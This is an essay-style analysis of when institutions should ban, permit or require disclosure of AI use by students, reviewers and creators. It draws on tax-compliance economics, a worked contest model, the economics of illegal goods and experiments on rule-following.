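The framework was partly a response to confusing evidence. In one laboratory experiment, higher fines increased compliance but more frequent audits did not, even though the expected penalty stayed the same. Other experiments found the reverse. In Minnesota, Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian had the state warn randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Low and middle earners then reported more income, but high earners reported less. According to Tax Notes, the letter worked best on people whose income no third party reported, and the drop among high earners came from those with this kind of income. The researchers guessed that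 wealthy taxpayers or their advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and the return as an opening bid.

The framework's weakness is that it can fit almost any of these results. Researchers can attribute a rise in compliance after an audit campaign to power, and a fall to damaged trust. To test the framework, they need to measure or manipulate power and trust separately, before they see the outcome.

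*Trust, Power, and Tax Compliance* surveyed a representative sample of 476 self-employed taxpayers and supported the main assumptions of the trust and power framework. Psychologie Aktuell's *Trust and legitimate power improve the tax compliance* describes experiments in more than 30 countries in which participants read about authorities with more or less power and trustworthiness, and said they would comply most when both were high. Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher (2014), in *Cooperative tax compliance*, judged that a growing body of research supported the framework and reported that several European countries had adopted cooperative schemes. Under the Dutch scheme, "horizontal monitoring", a company raises uncertain tax questions with the authority before filing, and the authority promises quick answers and fewer checks afterwards.

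Most of this evidence comes from asking people what they do or would do, and their answers are a poor guide to whether they evade tax. In 1988 Dick Hessing, Henk Elffers and Russell Weigel compared Dutch taxpayers' survey answers with the tax authority's records. Attitudes predicted whether people admitted to evasion but not whether the records showed it. The questionnaire studies may therefore show mainly that people who trust the authority describe themselves as honest, and they are much weaker evidence than the Danish audits.

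### Taxing what an inspector can see

When profits are too easy to hide, an authority can use a presumptive tax, which estimates what a person owes from a visible sign of income, such as turnover, floor space or the number of employees. Until 2021, Russia taxed many small shops on an assumed income based on the area of the sales floor. A shopkeeper had no reason to understate profits, because the tax did not depend on them.

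Pakistan provides some of the best evidence on how much a presumptive tax can recover. Companies there had to pay 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was more. The two amounts are equal when profits are 1.43% of turnover, so overstating costs saves a company tax only until its reported margin falls to 1.43%. Michael Best, Anne Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) found a large cluster of companies reporting margins close to that level. The turnover tax gave companies little reason to change how much they produced, so the cluster mainly reflected false costs. Best and colleagues estimated that taxing turnover reduced evasion by up to 60% to 70% of corporate income. In their model, switching from a profit tax to a turnover tax could raise revenue by 74% without lowering companies' total profits.

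A turnover tax is unfair to honest companies with thin margins. At a rate of 0.5%, a wholesaler whose profit is 1% of turnover pays half that profit in tax, while a company whose profit is 20% of turnover pays a fortieth. An authority that relies on a presumptive tax like this one accepts the unfairness because the tax is harder to evade.

People also change what the authority measures. In 1747 England revised its window tax so that houses with ten to fourteen windows owed sixpence per window on top of a flat charge. Houses with nine owed only the flat charge, so a tenth window added five shillings a year to the tax. Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found that unusually many houses had exactly nine windows. Kazuki Onji found that companies in Japan clustered just below the size limit for a simplified version of the sales tax, apparently because larger ones split up to qualify.

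It's less clear whether these taxes make people more honest later. They remove one reason to lie, but the Japanese companies found another. A shop taxed by floor space also has little need to keep accounts, so the tax authority knows less about its profits if the shop outgrows the scheme.

### Inviting people to come forward

A voluntary disclosure programme offers people who have already cheated a lower penalty, and usually protection from prosecution, if they declare what they hid. Between 2009 and 2018 the IRS ran several for Americans with undeclared foreign accounts. In the first, most participants paid the back taxes and interest, a penalty on the unpaid tax, and 20% of the highest balance in the account. More than 56,000 people took part in the programmes and paid $11.1 billion in total.

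Americans with undeclared offshore accounts had reason to fear that the IRS would find them even if they did not come forward. In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to hand over the names of American clients, and a 2010 law required foreign banks to report American customers. Niels Johannesen, Patrick Langetieg and colleagues (2020) estimated that the wider enforcement campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion, which brought in $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion of extra tax a year. Most of them did not use the IRS's voluntary disclosure programmes but started reporting their accounts without admitting to past evasion.

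Disclosure can have a lasting effect. Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman followed wealthy Norwegians who declared hidden accounts under an amnesty and found that the tax they paid rose by about 30% and stayed higher. These taxpayers did not offset the increase with more legal tax avoidance. Norway was receiving more information from foreign banks during these years, so people who had declared an account could not easily hide it again.

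Tax amnesties produce poorer results when nothing else changes. James Alm and William Beck studied tax collections in Colorado before and after a 1985 amnesty and found no long-run effect on their level or trend. In a laboratory experiment with Michael McKee, they found that participants complied less after an amnesty unless the experimenters also increased enforcement. An amnesty on its own may lead honest people to conclude that cheats get a discount, and people who expect another amnesty have a reason to delay complying.

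### What carries over to AI use

The main lesson for institutions is to base their rules on something a third party can see. The Danish taxpayers who hid 42% of their self-reported income could not hide their wages, which their employers reported. Neither appeals to honesty nor threats of an audit had nearly as much effect as employer reporting. A declaration of AI use that nobody else can check is like self-reported income. For an essay, the third party might be an invigilator, or a tutor who watches the student plan the argument. For a paper, it might be any reader who can look up the references.

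The tax model also shows why a penalty is unlikely to make a disclosure rule work without some such check. Here the tax rate, *t*, corresponds to the credibility discount, the marks or standing a person expects to lose by admitting AI use. Suppose a student expects to lose five marks out of a hundred by declaring AI use, and the university catches 2% of those who hide it. To deter a student who cares only about marks, the penalty would have to exceed 5 / 0.02 = 250 marks, but a zero on the essay takes away at most 100. If the student expected to lose only one mark, a penalty of more than 50 would be enough, so the university may achieve more by reducing the credibility discount than by increasing the punishment for hiding AI use. That is harder than it is for a government to cut a tax rate, though, because a university cannot simply instruct markers to think no less of a student who used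 AI.

People can evade partial records, such as a conference's log of what reviewers do with an approved model. Reviewers who want to break the rules can use a different model, just as the Ecuadorian firms moved their cheating to the costs they reported.

Institutions can also copy presumptive taxes by assuming that everyone uses AI in unsupervised work and setting the standard accordingly. The University of Sydney comes close to this by not letting teachers restrict AI in open assessments. Students then gain nothing by hiding AI use, but a student who works without AI is in the position of the wholesaler with thin margins and has to meet a standard set for people who had help. This matters less if the course is meant to teach students to use AI.

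The trust research is weaker, but its warning about fines for honest mistakes applies to AI rules, which are often less clear than tax law. A student who let a grammar tool rephrase a paragraph may not know whether that counts as AI use. If the university punishes that student for cheating, it could lose the goodwill on which unsupervised rules depend. Voluntary disclosure programmes are less promising for AI use, because the Americans with Swiss accounts had reason to expect that their banks would report them, while a student who used a chatbot last term has no such worry.

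Third-party reporting is hard to reproduce for AI use. Employers deduct wages from their own taxable profits, so an employer who understates a worker's pay to the authority usually pays more tax. Many employees also see the payroll records, and any of them could expose a false one. An AI company gains nothing by reporting its customers to their universities and would probably lose business if it did. Users can also switch companies, or run a model on their own computer, where no company has a record. Even a willing company could report only that someone asked for help with an essay, not how much of the answer reached the final draft.

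Tax authorities can also measure how much people cheat, because income leaves traces in bank accounts, invoices and stock, and a thorough auditor can usually find a good part of what was not reported. The Danish authority got its figures of 42% and 0.3% this way. A university that thoroughly investigated 1,000 randomly chosen take-home essays would still not know how many students had used AI, since many of those who had would have left no evidence.

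## When does economic theory favour permission over a ban?

An institution that cannot count its rule-breakers can still predict how people would respond to different rules if it makes some assumptions about their motives. The contest below illustrates this with invented numbers. Most of the people in it reason like the taxpayers in Allingham and Sandmo's model.

### A contest with 100 entrants

One hundred people work unsupervised on the same task. Forty are unconditional compliers, who obey a rule even when breaking it would benefit them. The other sixty do whatever gives them the higher expected score. AI adds 10 points to anyone's score. The organisers ban it, catch 2% of those who use it, and deduct 100 points from each person caught.

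A contestant who uses AI gains 10 points and loses 2 on average (0.02 × 100), so all sixty cheat. The organisers will probably catch one or two of them. Suppose the contestants' unaided scores are one point apart, with honest people and cheats at every level. Of the ten people within ten points below an honest contestant, the six who cheat will overtake that contestant. Honest contestants therefore fall about six places, and cheats rise about four.

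The ban starts to hold when the expected penalty matches the gain:

detection probability = gain / penalty = 10 / 100 = 10%.

All sixty contestants cheat if the detection rate is below 10%, and none do if it is above. Real contestants would differ in how much they gained from cheating and how risky they thought it was, so cheating would decline gradually as detection improved.

If the organisers allow AI instead, all 100 contestants use it, every score rises by 10 and the ranking is the same as if nobody had used it. Honest people no longer fall behind, but the score stops measuring unaided skill. If AI added 10 points to everyone's score, an employer could subtract them, but AI rarely helps people equally. Suppose it raises each score halfway to 90. A person who would have scored 50 now scores 70, and one who would have scored 70 scores 80. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to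 10, so luck on the day matters more. If a model can score 90 by itself, both can submit its work and the gap disappears.

Next, suppose that the organisers allow AI but require contestants to declare it, and that declaring it brings a credibility discount of 4 points. The sixty hide their use whenever the discount exceeds the expected penalty for hiding it. At 2% detection that penalty is 2 points, so they hide their use, while the forty declare theirs. Honest contestants are now 4 points behind the others instead of 10. The sixty would start to declare at a detection probability of 4%, or if the discount fell below 2 points. If the discount exceeded 10 points, honest contestants would do better not to use AI, and the disclosure rule would have the same effect as a ban that only they obeyed.

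Finally, the organisers add a supervised task and ban AI in it. Invigilators catch 90% of those who break the rule, so a cheat gains 10 points but loses 90 on average. Nobody cheats, and the score measures unaided skill. With a penalty of 100 points, catching 15% would also be enough to deter cheating. Alternatively, the organisers could keep the 90% detection rate and cut the penalty to 12 points, which would let them act on weaker evidence.

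| Rule | The 60 | The 40 | Points by which the honest trail | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, unsupervised (2% detection) | Use AI | Do not use AI | 10 | 10% |
| Permission | Use AI | Use AI | 0 | None |
| Disclosure, 4-point discount (2% detection) | Use AI and hide it | Use AI and declare it | 4 | 4% |
| Ban, supervised (90% detection) | Do not use AI | Do not use AI | 0 | 10% |

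### Changing the numbers

The number of unconditional compliers does not affect the 10% threshold, but it largely determines how much harm an unenforced ban does. If 95 of the 100 were compliers, an honest contestant would fall about half a place instead of six places, and nearly every score would still measure unaided skill. The organisers might then reasonably keep the ban even though they could not enforce it.

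The more AI raises a contestant's score, the larger the share of cheats the organisers must catch to deter cheating. Catching 2% would be enough if AI added 1 point, but they would have to catch 30% if it added 30 points. A ban can therefore fail as models improve, even if the rules, the detector and the contestants' honesty stay the same. The ban would still work for the supervised task at 30 points, because invigilators catch 90% of cheats.

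In principle, a heavier penalty lowers the chance of detection needed for deterrence. With a 500-point penalty, a 2% chance would be just enough. But by Andreoni's argument, a heavier penalty would also make detection less likely. If raising the penalty from 100 points to 600 cut the chance of detection from 2% to 0.3%, the expected penalty would fall from 2 points to 1.8.

False accusations also weaken the ban, because they reduce the advantage of being honest. If the organisers wrongly punish 1% of honest contestants, an honest person loses 1 point on average and a cheat loses 2, only 1 point more. The organisers would now have to catch 11% of cheats to deter the sixty.

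### Taxing a legal good instead of banning it

Economists have asked a similar question about goods that governments want people to use less. In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) compared banning a good, such as a drug, with taxing its legal sale.

A ban raises sellers' costs. Police confiscate some of their stock and punish some of them, and the rest spend money to avoid capture. Sellers pass these costs on to buyers, who buy less. For illegal drugs, most estimates suggest that a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by only about 5%. Buyers then spend about 4.5% more in total, because they buy 5% less at a 10% higher price. In a competitive market, sellers' revenue roughly equals their costs, so this spending measures the resources that go into producing, smuggling and hiding the drugs. A stricter ban therefore uses up more resources to supply less.

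A tax also raises the price and reduces consumption, but the extra money goes to the government. Becker and colleagues found that when demand responds this weakly to price, a ban is worthwhile only if the drug's harm to others is more than twice what users would pay for it. That holds even if enforcement costs the government nothing.

They also showed how a government could replace a ban with a tax. Suppose a drug costs 1 to make and the ban has pushed its price up to 3. The government legalises the drug, sets a tax of just under 2, and threatens untaxed sellers with the same punishments as before. Selling illegally still costs 3, and selling legally now costs slightly less. Sellers move to the legal market, people consume about as much as before, and the government collects the tax. With a stronger threat against untaxed sellers, it could set the tax higher and reduce consumption below its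 level under the ban.

In the contest, people who use AI lose 2 points on average under the organisers' enforcement. The organisers could allow AI, deduct just under 2 points from people who declare it, and keep the 100-point penalty for hiding it. The sixty would then declare their use, so enforcement too weak to support a ban can support a small deduction. If the deduction were 10 points, the sixty would go back to hiding their use.

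The argument depends on three assumptions, and all three are doubtful for AI use. One is that legalising the good does not greatly increase demand for it. Becker and colleagues said the evidence on this was unclear. In the contest the assumption is false, because legalising AI adds the forty compliers to the sixty people already using it.

Another assumption is that the government can enforce the tax as easily as the ban. Glaeser and Shleifer argued in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that limits on quantity can be the better policy when breaches are cheaper to detect than unpaid taxes. In an exam that bans chatbots, seeing one on a student's screen is enough to prove a breach. Under a disclosure rule, the invigilator would also have to check what the student had declared.

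The tax must also produce something useful. A government can spend tax revenue, but a university gains nothing from the points it deducts. In a contest with fixed prizes, however, the deduction benefits a rival, who moves up.

Becker and colleagues also noted that during Prohibition in the United States, most legal alcohol producers left the business, and others who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. An unenforced ban on AI likewise gives an advantage to contestants who are good at disguising AI-written text.

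### Lighter penalties for people who report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed a general form of this bargain, in which people who admit breaking a rule pay less than people the authority catches.

In their model, a person breaks the rule if the gain is at least the expected sanction, which is the probability of punishment times the sanction. A person who has broken the rule reports it if the reduced sanction for reporting is no higher than the expected sanction. If the authority sets the two sanctions equal, the same people break the rule as before, because they face the same sanction on average. But they now report themselves, so the authority need not investigate them.

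Suppose the contest organisers achieve their 2% detection rate by investigating ten of the 100 contestants, with a 20% chance of finding proof against a user. They then offer a 2-point deduction to anyone who admits using AI. The sixty users accept, and investigating one in ten of the remaining forty contestants takes four investigations instead of ten. Users who dislike risk also gain, because they prefer a certain loss of 2 points to a 2% chance of losing 100, and would accept a deduction somewhat above 2.

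The offer doesn't reduce cheating, because people still benefit from using AI. But the organisers spend less on enforcement and learn who used it. Readers can then interpret the scores correctly, a benefit that Kaplow and Shavell's model does not include.

If everyone who used AI admits it under this scheme, investigators can still make mistakes, and everyone the organisers go on to punish is innocent. The organisers cannot stop investigating, because users would have no reason to come forward once they learned that investigations had ended. Kaplow and Shavell found that errors make self-reporting more attractive relative to ordinary enforcement. Errors force the authority to investigate more people to achieve the same deterrence, so it saves more when the guilty report themselves. This saving does little to help a student who wrote every word of an essay and fails an investigation.

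Self-reporting also has administrative costs. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, an authority that examines one person in ten saves money through self-reporting only if each examination costs more than nine times as much as handling a report. A misconduct investigation might well cost that much. Self-reporting saves nothing when officers watch for violations. The police would need just as many officers at the roadside if some drivers told them in advance that they would speed, and an exam hall needs the same number of invigilators however many students confess.

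Some people will not report their AI use because they know they are unlikely to be caught. Suppose that thirty of the sixty users are careless and have a 4% chance of being caught, while the other thirty edit their text carefully and have almost no chance. The average is still 2%, but only the careless users would now accept a 2-point deduction for reporting.

### Who sets the discount?

In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the authority chooses how much to reduce the penalty, but a university or journal cannot set the credibility discount, and its readers may not agree on one. If half the judges in the contest used AI themselves and deducted nothing, and the other half deducted 8 points, a contestant who did not know which judge to expect would face an average discount of 4 points.

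Some experiments have found a similar pattern. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at a large Chinese technology company in which colleagues rated engineers 9% less competent when they used AI. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

In their own experiment, Butler and colleagues asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code, each with a randomly chosen note saying whether the author had used AI. Almost all of the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. They rated authors as about equally competent whether or not the note said AI had been used, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in China. Labelling an author as junior did lower the ratings. But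 the note on AI was part of a short message, and Butler and colleagues did not check how many engineers noticed it. If many missed it, that would also explain the lack of a penalty.

The size of the discount may depend on how much the AI did. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), researchers had AI models review 150 real submissions to ICLR 2027, changing only the statement about AI use. Ratings did not differ significantly when the statement disclosed help with writing, code or research. Every AI reviewer gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done all the work. If human readers react the same way, authors have little reason to hide small amounts of help but good reason to describe heavy use as light.

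*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites research finding that people conceal AI use more when the stakes are high and when others will judge them personally by the work. Freelancers depend on public ratings for their next job, so they may face a larger discount than a salaried engineer whose colleagues all use the same tools.

### When does compulsory disclosure pay?

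A platform such as YouTube can set the penalty for hiding AI use but cannot control how viewers react to it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models such a platform, which already runs an AI detector and must decide whether to require creators to label AI content themselves.

Each creator makes one piece of content, by hand or with AI. A handmade piece has a quality of 1. An AI piece costs less to make and may be of lower or higher quality. Viewers discount anything labelled as AI by an amount that varies between creators. Without a disclosure rule, AI content gets a label only if the detector identifies it. With the rule, a creator who uses AI either declares it and accepts the viewers' discount, or hides it and risks a fine and a further loss of trust.

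Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a detector that is right 60% of the time and a 20% loss of value when viewers learn that a creator hid AI use. If a creator's AI piece has a quality of 1 and viewers value it at 70% of that once it is labelled, declaring earns 0.70. Hiding earns 1 if the detector misses the piece and 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 if the detector catches it. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.736, so the creator hides. A fine of 0.11 for creators who are caught lowers the average to 0.67, and the creator declares.

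The model can also be used to compare the two rules across all creators. Suppose that the platform takes 30% of revenue, a handmade piece costs half of what it earns, and AI halves that cost without changing the quality. Without the disclosure rule, about 60% of creators use AI. With the rule and the fine of 0.11, about 36% do, and all of them declare it. The platform's revenue rises by about 5%, while creators' total surplus (earnings after commission and costs) falls by about 11%. Creators lose because some return to making content by hand and give up the cost saving, while those who still use AI can no longer avoid the label. The platform gains because it takes a share of revenue but pays none of the production costs, so it prefers handmade work to AI work that viewers value less.

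With these numbers, the platform prefers the disclosure rule only while the quality of AI content stays below about 1.35. Above that, the labels discourage viewers from content that is better than handmade work. Wu and colleagues find that, in general, the platform prefers compulsory disclosure only when the value of AI content and the cost saving are both intermediate. Where the rule makes a difference, it always reduces creators' total surplus. It raises the average quality of content if AI work is worse than human work, and can lower it if AI work is better. As AI improves, the platform's best fine falls from one large enough to deter creators from hiding AI use to zero.

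Several assumptions limit how far this applies to schools and journals. The model assumes that the detector is right more than half the time and that a wrongly flagged creator can always clear their name at no cost. Its surplus also counts only creators, leaving out any value that viewers get from knowing how someone made a video. A platform earns money from viewers' attention, whereas an examiner wants to know what a student can do and may gladly accept a rule that makes every student's essay worse. The model's lesson for these institutions is that a disclosure rule burdens the people who obey it, as it does the forty honest contestants.

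### Unequal gains

The contest model assumes that AI helps everyone equally. Critics of permission can reply that it helps some people much more, so legalising it would change who wins. People make the same argument about drugs in sport. Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, modelled two athletes who secretly decide whether to take a drug that helps the weaker one more. If the favourite would win 80% of the time when neither dopes, an athlete who dopes alone always wins, and doping costs 45% of the value of the prize, then in equilibrium the favourite dopes 58% of the time and the underdog 42%. The favourite then wins 73% of the time, and both athletes are worse off than if the drug did not exist.

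In this example the favourite wins less often because the athletes sometimes make different choices. If the drug cost less than 20% of the prize, both would always take it and the favourite would again win 80% of the time. AI is usually cheap, which suggests that it would be better for everyone to use it than for some to use it secretly. But Berentsen assumes that the odds do not change when both athletes dope. If an AI outperforms both contestants, the odds might move towards 50–50.

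Chwang, in *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned*, accepts that some athletes gain more than others but still favours a ban. He argues that each athlete would most like to be the only one allowed to dope, would next prefer a ban that everyone obeys, then permission for everyone, and would least like to be the only one who abstains. He considers a ban better because legalising drugs only moves prizes between athletes and harms the health of those who dope.

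Chwang explicitly assumes that the ban is enforceable. Without enforcement, his own ranking implies that honest athletes would be better off under permission, because the ban leaves them with the worst outcome, competing clean while others dope. His argument also depends on the drug harming its users. AI may harm students if they learn less by using it, but it is harder to see how it harms a scientist who uses it to correct grammar. The argument is also weaker when people value the work for its own sake. Chwang gives the example of a musician who takes a drug to calm her nerves, where listeners care how well she plays as well as whether she plays better than her rivals.

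Another response to unequal gains is to change the task. Qiu, Yu and Xu (*Performance Manipulation*, 2026) modelled contests in which people divide their effort between routine work, which AI makes more productive, and creative work, in which talented people have an advantage. Scores reflect talent as long as creative work counts for enough. Once AI is powerful enough, everyone relies on routine work and scores no longer show who is talented. Qiu and colleagues recommend tasks that depend mainly on creative work, and larger prizes for the best entrants.

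They tested part of the model on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than weaker contestants, but about the same number of routine techniques. The programs date from before ChatGPT, so they show only that scores can reveal talent when AI is weak. The recommended tasks also work only if AI is little help with creative work, and organisers will find such tasks harder to write as models improve.

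### More people using AI

Permission may also increase total use, as it does in the contest, where the number of people using AI rises from 60 to 100. Whether that matters depends on how the harm of AI use itself compares with the extra harm of hiding it.

Suppose that each person's AI use does harm *u*, after subtracting any benefits, and that hiding it does extra harm *h*, by misleading readers and pushing honest people down the ranking. The unenforced ban does harm 60(*u* + *h*), and permission does harm 100*u*. Permission is better if 60*h* > 40*u*, or

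*h* > (40 / 60)*u*.

Hiding must therefore do at least two-thirds as much harm as the use itself. If 95 of the 100 complied, hiding would have to do more than 19 times as much harm as the use. A university that thinks students learn much less when they use AI, and that most of them obey its ban, has good reason to keep it. A journal that thinks AI use does authors no harm has no such reason, since *u* is then zero or less.

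A weakly enforced ban does not necessarily reduce AI use among those who break it. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models writers who choose how much of a text to leave to a model and how much to edit it afterwards to avoid detection. Suppose the detector looks for stock phrases, which also make the text worse. Without a detector, a writer may limit how much the model writes because removing those phrases takes more effort than it is worth. With a detector, the writer has to remove them anyway, and so has less reason to limit the model's share. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that some writers will use AI more in such cases. Others use it less, and may produce worse work because they give up help that the detector was not looking for. Both reactions are therefore possible, but the proof does not establish how common they are.

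Permission could also attract more entrants. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) reports that competition on Kaggle and the freelance hiring site Freelancer increased sharply after ChatGPT appeared. This does not show the effect of permission, because AI makes it easier to enter a contest whatever the rules are. Organisers can respond with a qualifying round or a published cut-off score, but if they exclude too many people, those who remain face less competition and may work less hard.

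### Going back

An institution that legalises AI may struggle to ban it again. If ten of the forty compliers came to regard AI as a normal tool while it was legal, a new ban would start with only thirty compliers and do more harm than the old one. This is a reason to delay legalising AI if detection seems likely to improve soon. An organiser who can catch 8% of cheats and expects to catch 12% next year should probably keep the ban, since the threshold for a ban is 10%.

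Waiting has a drawback, though, because an unenforced ban can also discourage people who comply. An honest contestant who falls six places in every contest has a growing reason to cheat or quit. Waiting also makes less sense if AI is improving faster than detection. If AI's gain rises from 10 points to 15 over the same year, the threshold rises to 15%, and an organiser who can then catch 12% has moved further from enforcing the ban.

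Institutions can also permit AI in a way that is easier to reverse. They can try it for one term or in one event, or run both sets of rules side by side, as the CCLA and ICML do, so that some people continue to work under a ban. They can also use supervised tasks to track what people can do without AI, and a drop in those scores would be evidence that permission had gone too far.

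## Who obeys a ban that cannot be enforced?

The figure of forty unconditional compliers in the contest was an assumption. The harm from an unenforced ban depends largely on the true number, which seems to vary a great deal with the setting. Experiments, student surveys and the history of other widely broken rules provide evidence about this number.

### What a rule can do without enforcement

A law can change behaviour just by stating what a society approves of, which legal scholars call its expressive function. Patricia Funk tested this idea in 2007 on Swiss cantons that had made voting compulsory but fined non-voters only a token sum. When the cantons abolished the duty to vote, turnout fell significantly.

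Hoeft et al. (2025) explain that people without a legal norm to go by may decide much as economists imagine, by weighing every reason for and against an act. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's view, a norm gives them a reason to stop weighing. Without a ban, a student with an essay due at midnight might ask how much a machine-written paragraph would help, who would notice and whether it would hurt anyone. A student who accepts the ban does not consider these questions.

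A flat ban also denies cheats an excuse. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, propose that societies use categorical rules to deal with ambiguity about who is failing to cooperate. Suppose a university allows AI for "improving expression", and a classmate forwards a chat log in which a model rewrote every paragraph of a student's essay. The student can argue that this was improving expression. Under a flat ban, the log would show that the student broke the rule. But the ban also forbids harmless uses, and some ambiguity remains because people disagree about whether a grammar checker counts as AI.

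Some bans are justified even if violations can't be detected. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a public chatbot has disclosed it to a company, whether or not anyone finds out. Reviewers do break such rules (some at ICML used AI after agreeing not to), but each one who obeys keeps a paper private, so a ban that half of them obey does roughly half as much good as one that all of them obey. Reviewers who obey aren't at a disadvantage, because reviewers don't compete for a rank. Partial obedience does much more damage in an exam or a contest, where it makes the result unfair. But confidentiality justifies only a narrow ban, because a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer discloses nothing.

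### How many people obey when nobody is watching?

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) measured obedience in an online task that gave people almost no reason to obey. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said the rule was to wait until the light turned green. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty, while waiting cost participants about half of their possible earnings.

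About 66% waited. The figure fell to 58% when the researchers first checked that participants understood what waiting would cost them.

Only some of these people would obey whatever others did. Gächter and colleagues asked another 159 participants whether they would wait at each level of obedience by others. Twenty per cent would wait in every case and 34% in none. Another 31% would wait once enough others did, and the remaining 15% had no steady pattern. On average, 28.5% would wait if hardly anyone else did, and 56% if nearly everyone did. If obedience rises evenly between these two points, and people know how many others obey, it settles at about 38%, where the share willing to wait equals the share who do. A flouted ban would therefore lose many followers but keep a good number.

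Gächter and colleagues also let participants watch others perform the task. In groups of two or more, a single visible rule-breaker reduced obedience by about eight percentage points. When all six of the others jumped the light, 55% of participants still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that seeing violations led to more violations.

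Weak enforcement made almost no difference. In a version of the task where breaking the rule also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. When rule-breakers also had a 10% chance of losing all their money, 62% waited. When that chance was 90%, 78% did. A university that catches one student in ten might therefore get about the same obedience as one that catches nobody. The contest model predicts the same for people whose gain from breaking the rule exceeds the expected penalty.

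In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman attributes the results partly to a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules. That explanation is generous, since the rule had no apparent purpose. A ban on AI has reasons behind it, and obedience rose by seven points when breaking the rule cost the Red Cross a dollar. But participants risked only small sums and had no rivals, whereas a student who obeys an AI ban may repeatedly see classmates who ignore it get better marks.

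### What students say they would do

For *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026), Contractor and Reyes surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. They asked how likely students were to use AI in a class under each of four policies. The share who said they were likely or extremely likely to use it was 52.5% with no restrictions, 42.2% with no explicit policy, 40.9% if students had to cite their use, and 13.3% under a ban.

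The citation requirement deterred nearly 12% of students. Some may have feared that citing AI would make their work seem less credible. Others may not have known what to write, since only 31.4% said they knew how to cite AI properly.

These figures are stated intentions, and students may behave differently when a deadline is close. Only 27% of the college's students answered the survey. Respondents also rated all four policies in a single question, which encourages people to score the ban visibly lower than the rest, so Contractor and Reyes treat the 39.2-point gap between a ban and unrestricted use as only suggestive.

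In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed 595 students at the Norwegian School of Economics. Each student read about an imaginary eight-week course on environmental policy in which the professor either allowed or forbade ChatGPT during coursework. The researchers assigned each student one version at random, so no student was comparing the two policies.

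| Students likely to use AI | If allowed | If banned | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury, all students | 52.5% | 13.3% | 39.2 |
| Norway, men | 87.3% | 66.7% | 20.7 |
| Norway, women | 82.8% | 45.6% | 37.2 |

A ban reduced intended use by a similar order of magnitude in both places, but 13% of Middlebury students and more than half of the Norwegians still intended to use AI. The Norwegian school's students are among the country's heaviest users of AI. The survey's wording probably matters too, because some of the Norwegians read that the course would end with an in-person exam. AI could then only have helped them study, and many students would see little wrong with ignoring a ban on that. The Norwegian survey was also anonymous, and students filled it in during lectures.

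### Men, women and unequal obedience

In the Norwegian study, the ban created most of the difference between men's and women's intended AI use. If AI adds 10 points to the mark of anyone who uses it, and students do as they say, men gain an average of 0.45 points more than women when the professor allows AI and 2.1 points more when the professor bans it. Women with the highest admission grades were the most obedient and did not intend to use AI under a ban, while men at every grade level did.

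The difference was in the same direction at Middlebury, where men were substantially more likely than women to say they would use AI even if the class prohibited it.

It is less clear why women and men respond differently to a ban. In the Norwegian study, 50% of women and 64% of men disagreed that using AI for assignments was cheating. *Is ChatGPT Massively Used by Students Nowadays?* (2024) suggests that women may care more about academic integrity. The Collegian's *The new gender gap* (2026) cites a survey at Fresno State, a Californian university, in which 60.6% of women and 49.7% of men said they would be embarrassed if people found out they used AI. But in an earlier version of the Norwegian study, Carvajal and colleagues found that attitudes to AI, grades and willingness to take risks did not explain the different responses to the ban. They concluded that women were probably more inclined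 to follow rules or to trust the professor.

In Gächter and colleagues' experiments, obedience at the traffic light hardly varied with personal characteristics, which is evidence against a general difference in rule-following. Perhaps the difference arises in classrooms, where the student knows the professor who set the rule, and not in games with strangers, but neither study can settle this.

A professor who bans AI to keep the course fair may thus be shifting marks from students who obey the ban to students who break it, more of whom are men. Students who obey may also lose practice with a tool that employers value. In a companion experiment with 1,143 Norwegian managers, Carvajal and colleagues found that women with top grades got ratings 7.6% higher if their profile listed AI skills. Men got no such increase. The women with the most to gain from AI skills were therefore also the most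 likely to obey a ban.

### What students actually do

Surveys of actual use suggest less obedience than the Middlebury students promised. According to Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026), 57% of 3,801 American students surveyed in October 2025 used AI for coursework at least weekly, while 42% said that their college discouraged AI use and 11% that it prohibited it. These figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of the students used AI weekly at a college that discouraged or prohibited it. *Most College Students Use AI Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (Price, 2026) also reports that many students at such colleges use AI. But discouragement is not a ban, and these totals would be possible even if every student at a college that prohibited AI had obeyed.

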